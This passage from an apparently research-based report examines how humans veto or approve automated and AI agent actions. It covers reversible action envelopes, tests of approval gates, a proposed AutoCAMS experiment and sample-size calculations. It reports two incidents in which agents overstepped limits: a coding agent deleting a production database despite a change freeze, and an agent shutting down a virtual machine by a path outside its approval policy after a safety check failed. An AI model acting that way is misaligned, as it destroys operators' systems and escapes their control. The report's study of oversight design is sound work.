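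The reasoning resembles Inagaki's case for approving life-saving actions in advance. When a decision is needed sooner than a competent person can review it, an approval step becomes a formality, and people eventually remove it because it slows them down. Ghanem writes about software security, where the machine might block a suspicious source of traffic and lift the block automatically after a while. The shop's agent might similarly limit each job to a small share of the connections for ten minutes, so that a limit based on a wrong diagnosis would soon expire. A supervisor can halt such actions but gets no countdown before they start, so this is closer to an override than to a veto design.

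It is less clear that the restart belongs in the envelope. Payments interrupted by the restart are not restored when the database comes back, so the action is not fully reversible even if the database is running again within a minute. A restart also clears the memory that an engineer would have examined for a leak. If the disk is full, the database may not start again.

The person who sets an agent's limits may misjudge which actions are reversible or harmless. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live production database despite a declared freeze on changes. The agent could not undo the deletion, but a snapshot that the platform kept outside the agent's control made recovery possible. Ghanem's framework allows a machine to isolate a production server at speed only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. That condition is sensible, although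 a test cannot guarantee that restoration will still work after the system changes. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause damage in combination. Restarting one of three copies of a database interrupts little, but restarting all three at once takes the database offline, so the machine needs a limit on how many actions it takes as well as on which ones.

The agent should not decide for itself whether it has met the conditions. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and wrongly shut the machine down through a path that the approval policy did not cover. Microsoft is now building a separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning, that assesses the operation, its target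 and whether the evidence is current. With this guard, a person decides when a check is missing.

### Evidence about the software and about its reviewers

Fatmi tested the Faramesh gate on a single workstation. All 200 time-outs and emergency stops ended in denial or further deferral, and no action ran twice despite a million duplicate requests. In another test, 500 processes waited for one approval, and all received the same decision, most within 8.4 milliseconds of the approval's arrival. That measurement excludes the time a person takes to give approval.

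*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different gate on simulated agents of the kind that control robots. Across 1,000 randomised trials, the gate intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the share of cases in which the agent carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2% with the gate. Checking a command only before it starts would not help in those cases.

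Both tests concern whether software enforces its rules. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) examines a separate question, whether the rules let the right repairs through, in a simulated chemical plant. Language-model agents diagnosed faults and proposed repairs in 20 scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With three of the four models, agents whose proposals went through some form of validation reduced the number of stoppages to between five and eight.

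The fourth and smallest model showed that the kind of check matters.

| Check on the smallest model's proposals | Scenarios in which the plant stopped, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 7 |
| A language model acting as judge | 15 |

The difference of two scenarios, 13 versus 15, is weak evidence that the judge made things worse, but the judge clearly did not match the fixed rules.

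These three evaluations involved no human reviewers, so they do not measure how often an engineer would stop a mistaken restart. Ghanem makes two predictions about reviewers but does not test them. One is that people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own will be more likely to miss its errors. As indirect support, Ghanem cites a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues, in which participants wrote code rather than approving actions. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

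The other prediction is that when there are many requests, auditing a sample of actions inside an envelope will catch more errors than asking for approval of each one. For a small audit to catch more, routine would have to make approvers much less careful. An audit of a random 10% of actions finds on average at most 10% of the wrong ones, unless one discovery leads the auditors to similar errors, and it finds them only after they have happened. In the first Berlin experiment, participants who had to confirm the aid's plan still rejected 64% of wrong diagnoses.

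## How to test a veto design for fault management

A designer who wants to know how often a crew would veto the automated response to a wrong "valve leak" message within 20 seconds needs a new study, because tests of software that holds an AI agent's actions for review don't include human reviewers, and the experiments on wrong diagnoses had no time limit for a veto. AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, is a good starting point because researchers plant the faults and so know the true cause of each one.

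### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed vetoes | Wrong proposals that take effect, as a share of all wrong proposals |
| Wrongful vetoes | Right proposals that the crew stops, as a share of all right proposals |
| Unfinished checks | Windows that end while the crew is still comparing gauges, as a share of all windows |
| Readings consulted | Share of the readings needed to judge the diagnosis that the crew opens before the window ends |
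| Time to recovery | Seconds from the alarm to the correct repair |
| Harm to the process | Seconds that oxygen or pressure spends outside its safe range, and how far outside |
| Performance without the controller | The crew's results after the controller fails, compared with its results before it had one |

A test should measure both missed and wrongful vetoes, because a crew that vetoes every action will have no missed vetoes. It should also measure time to recovery and harm, because a correct veto may not resolve the fault. For example, a crew may correctly stop a valve from closing and still lose cabin pressure because they cannot find the real fault.

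The software should keep recording presses of the veto button after the window closes, to detect checks the crew had not finished in time. A press two seconds too late has no effect on the valve, but it shows that the crew had found a reason to object and that the window was too short.

Counting the readings that participants open can also mislead. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguished necessary readings from those that were only useful. Over three blocks with a correct aid, participants opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A total click count would have made them look increasingly careless, although they had mostly dropped redundant checks.

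Researchers should also measure how well the crew does its other work. In that experiment, users of the most automated aid became better at recording carbon dioxide levels on time as soon as they received the aid. A veto window that requires the crew's full attention every few minutes could cancel that benefit.

### Why a low veto rate proves little

Operators usually know how many actions people have vetoed, because the software records it. This number is hard to interpret. If *q* is again the share of proposals that are wrong, *m* the share of those that take effect and *v* the share of right ones that the crew stops, the veto rate is

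*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*v*.

A good controller with an attentive crew can produce the same rate as a poor controller with an inattentive one. The following invented figures are for 10,000 proposals.

| | Good controller, attentive crew | Poor controller, inattentive crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 90 | 100 |
| Right proposals stopped | 99 | 90 |
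| Total vetoes | 189 (1.9%) | 190 (1.9%) |
| Missed vetoes | 10 | 900 |

Reviewing the vetoes would not reveal the difference either, because about half of them are justified in both cases. The 900 missed vetoes are among the actions that nobody stopped, so a reviewer has to examine a sample of those actions and find the true fault in each, for example by inspecting the valve afterwards. In a simulator, the researchers already know the true fault.

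### How much the operator changes the outcome

A test can also measure how much difference the person makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, the human's actual contribution to what the system does. They distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns. A crew may have a duty to stop wrong closures but little influence over whether the valve closes, because it cannot see how the controller reached its diagnosis or has no gauge independent of the controller.

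The model divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. It then uses information theory to follow what the human and the automation each contribute. The basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

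In a simplified calculation that leaves out most of Douer and Meyer's model, the crew's share is the uncertainty about the valve that remains once the controller's proposal is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the valve. For example, a controller might handle 1,000 alarms, announcing a closure in 500 and leaving the valve open in the other 500.

| What the crew does with the 500 announcements | Closures | Crew's share |
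|---|---|---|
| Never vetoes | 500 | 0% |
| Vetoes 5% | 475 | 14% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 250 | 62% |

The coin-tossing crew has by far the most influence but exercises no judgement. A careful crew supervising a perfect controller would have a share of 0%, and so would a sleeping crew. The share measures only influence, so a designer should read it alongside missed and wrongful vetoes.

Douer and Meyer apply their model to autonomous weapons. They find that the human's share is often low even when people perform major functions, and conclude that "human in the loop" policies are misleading. This is a warning for veto designs, in which a company could hold the crew responsible for actions they hardly affected.

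The model assumes that the behaviour of people and machines does not change over time, but participants in the Berlin experiments became more careful after seeing the aid fail. It also assumes full knowledge of how the human and the automation behave, which a designer lacks before running a study. It does not account for timing, so to compare a 20-second window with a 40-second one, researchers would have to measure how the crew behaves under each and calculate the share separately.

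It also gives an average over many future events, so it cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular accident. For that, Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that assigns a person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that person's action to make a difference. Suppose two crew members must both press a button to stop the valve, and neither does. Pressing one button would have made a difference only if the other had also been pressed, so *N* is 1 and each person has a responsibility of one half. If either button alone could have stopped the valve, each would have a responsibility of 1.

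### A study that compares the defaults

Researchers could train participants until they can diagnose every fault unaided, then randomly assign them to four groups that all face the same faults.

| Group | What happens at the alarm | If the participant does nothing for 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The screen shows the diagnosis, the planned action and a countdown | The valve closes |
| Consent | The screen shows the same information and asks for approval | The request expires and the valve stays open |
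| Immediate action with notice | The screen shows the same information as the valve closes | The valve stays closed |
| No aid | Only the alarm sounds | The valve stays open |

The 40 seconds are an example, and researchers should set the actual figure in a pilot study, based on how long people take to catch wrong diagnoses. People in Berlin took longer to catch these than to accept correct ones. Participants in the third group cannot veto anything, so researchers would record whether they reopen a wrongly closed valve within 40 seconds and how much oxygen the cabin loses in the meantime. The group without an aid shows whether the faults with wrong diagnoses are unusually difficult in themselves.

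The consent group should also wait the full 40 seconds, even after approving. Otherwise the groups would differ in time pressure as well as in the default. Manzey and colleagues raised this objection to the 2002 experiment with a veto clock. A fifth group, for whom approval takes effect immediately, would show the effect of the wait.

Each participant would go through the same stages:

1. Manage a set of faults without the controller, to provide a baseline.
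2. Work with the controller while it diagnoses every fault correctly.
3. Receive the first wrong diagnosis, without any sign that this fault is special.
4. Receive several more wrong diagnoses, mixed with correct ones.
5. Lose the controller completely and manage the remaining faults alone.

The first wrong diagnosis has to come before the loss of support, because any visible failure may make people more careful. But people who lose the controller at stage 5 will then already know that it can be wrong. To learn how people who don't know this cope with the loss, the researchers would need additional participants who skip stages 3 and 4.

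Every wrong diagnosis should have a cause that a trained person could discover, such as a drifting pressure sensor. If the errors were random, participants could learn only how often the controller fails, whereas a real crew may learn the conditions in which its diagnoses are doubtful. To detect some of the later errors, participants should have to change a setting and watch the result, because participants in Berlin who used the most automated aid tended to skip that kind of test.

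### Telling the silences apart

Researchers cannot distinguish the four kinds of silence using the software log alone. They can combine it with an eye tracker, which records where people look, and with questions asked as soon as the window closes.

| Kind of silence | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Checked agreement | The participant opened every necessary reading, can state the values and had decided to let the action proceed |
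| Unchecked agreement | The participant read the message and decided to let the action proceed, but skipped a reading or cannot state its value |
| No decision yet | The participant never looked at the message, was still checking, or pressed the button too late |
| Inability to respond | The participant was away from the controls, or the button did not work |

The researchers must stop the simulation to ask the questions, as Manzey and colleagues did in their second experiment. They then cannot observe the recovery or the harm from that fault. They could stop the simulation for a random half of the participants and let it continue for the rest. Both halves would still count towards the rate of missed vetoes, because the software would record whether the action had gone ahead before the questions appeared.

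An optional "Agree" button would be an easier way to identify participants who agree, since anyone who pressed neither it nor the veto button would be undecided or unable to respond. But participants might feel obliged to answer and start pressing "Agree" from habit, and the researchers would then be testing a different design.

Researchers should not make participants lose consciousness, so they have to simulate an inability to respond. They could send participants to another room shortly before some alarms, or disconnect the veto button without warning. These trials test whether the system behaves sensibly when no answer is possible, and researchers should exclude them when calculating how well people judge diagnoses.

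### How many participants

Each participant can encounter a first wrong diagnosis only once, so 14 participants provide 14 observations of it, however many hours they spend in the simulator.

In the first Berlin experiment, five of the 14 users of the most automated aid (36%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%, which is roughly the range of true rates compatible with this result.

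Suppose a designer puts the flow reading next to the "valve leak" message and hopes that this will halve the missed vetoes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of missed vetoes with the old and the new screen. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of success. For a fall from 36% to 18%, the formula gives 92 people per group.

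| Missed vetoes with the old screen | With the new screen | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 36% | 18% | 92 |
| 20% | 10% | 197 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

An exact test would need roughly 10% to 15% more participants. With 14 people in each group, a real fall from 36% to 18% would reach statistical significance less than 20% of the time, so a study of that size would probably miss a very valuable improvement. The 36% comes from a consent design, so it is only a planning figure.

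The same calculation applies to a halving between any two groups in the proposed study. Comparing the veto, consent and immediate-action groups with one another involves three comparisons, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed in each group from 92 to about 123. The three groups would then need about 369 people in total, in addition to the group without an aid.

The later wrong diagnoses at stage 4 add information, but less than testing more people would, because a person who is careless once tends to be careless again. If each participant receives *k* wrong diagnoses and the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, those diagnoses are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent observations. With five wrong diagnoses and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.3 observations, so 41 people per group would be enough to detect the fall from 36% to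 18%. This smaller study would measure how often people miss errors once they know that errors occur. Designers need both this rate and the rate for the first error, because the first-error rate applies to a controller that has never been wrong in the crew's experience, while the later rate applies to one that is wrong every month.

### What experiments on degrees of automation have found

Much larger samples exist for the broader question of what happens as automation takes over more of a task. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. A rank correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there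 was no trend.

| Result | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | −0.24 |

So more automation helped while it worked but made its loss harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

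The pattern was strongest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure rests on little evidence, because only two of the six measured this, and both came from the Berlin laboratory. It is also little help in choosing between consent and veto, because the automation selects the action in both designs.

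The breakdowns in these experiments were complete losses of support. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness and combined it with questionnaires and other measures, so its −0.34 does not directly measure missed vetoes. It also treated statistically nonsignificant differences as ties, which could hide real effects in small experiments.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory that compared consent with other levels of automation. Sixteen employees ran a simulated chemical plant with seven quantities to keep within limits. Each person used four versions, none of which gave the operator a set time to veto an action before it went ahead. In the manual version, the operator did everything. In the intermediate version, the software proposed a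 correction, estimated how soon the problem would occur, and acted only if the operator confirmed. In the adaptable version, operators chose which parts of the plant to hand over to the software. In the automatic version, the software ran the plant and the operator watched.

Faults included pumps that gradually lost flow with no explicit warning. The researchers measured how many seconds the plant spent outside its limits in the minute after each fault. For comparison, they took the same measurement during ordinary operation, in the minute before a planned production change.

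| Version | Ordinary operation | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 s | 5.8 s |
| Intermediate (consent) | 1.8 s | 7.0 s |
| Adaptable | 0.8 s | 11.9 s |
| Automatic | 0.2 s | 16.7 s |

The order reverses completely. If every second outside the limits does equal harm, the consent version beats the automatic one when faults affect more than about 14% of the minutes, and the manual version does so only above about 34%. Few plants have faults that often, but a second outside the limits may be far more dangerous after a fault than in ordinary operation, which would lower both thresholds.

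Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, and individuals' average time outside the limits after a fault ranged from 2 to 35 seconds. Participants met two faults in every 20-minute session, so they expected faults. The overall average fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, although all participants had passed a competence test before the first day.

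In the Idaho study, the researchers froze the screen and asked participants which of the seven quantities were out of range. Participants averaged 6.92 out of 7, too close to a perfect score to separate the versions. They did slightly worse in the manual version, possibly because more quantities were out of range there. A study of vetoes should instead ask about the reading that contradicts the diagnosis.

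### Whether results from students apply to professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect occurs in real control rooms. They argued in an earlier reply that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so the combined results of simple experiments cannot predict what happens in a power station. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested for the effect with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation instead of falling, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

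Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. The automation, a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures, kept working, and the failure was a plant valve that did not close. In the valve example, this corresponds to a real leak with a working controller. The result is therefore evidence about stage 2 of the proposed study, in which the controller diagnoses real faults correctly, but not about stages 3 to 5.

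Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This criticism applies especially to fault management, because some AutoCAMS participants opened the right gauge but could not say what it had shown. Wickens and colleagues added that the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. They also noted that the operators had reported more trouble staying involved when automation was higher.

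Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their case also draws on other simulator studies, which they present together in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators losing track of events, but concluded after expert review that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In an experiment with computerised procedures, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The slides describe the participants in this experiment as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

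Wickens and colleagues argue more convincingly about what the 2020 experiment tested. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence on professionals, and that designers should not apply the students' error rates to a control room. Neither side has shown how often licensed operators stop a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers cannot easily recruit 92 licensed crews per group, and a crew that decides together counts as one observation even if it has three members. They can instead run the large comparison with students and then repeat the most important conditions with professionals. The NRC did something similar in its research on control-room tasks, running three experiments on novices and then a fourth on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

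Even a small sample of professionals can correct a badly mistaken estimate. If 10 of 20 professional crews let the wrong valve close, the exact 95% interval for the true rate would be about 27% to 73%, and a designer could no longer assume that professionals rarely miss such errors. If none of the 20 did, the interval would still extend to about 17%. That would rule out a rate as high as the 36% in the student experiment, but it would not be enough evidence to approve a design in which a single missed veto could kill the crew.
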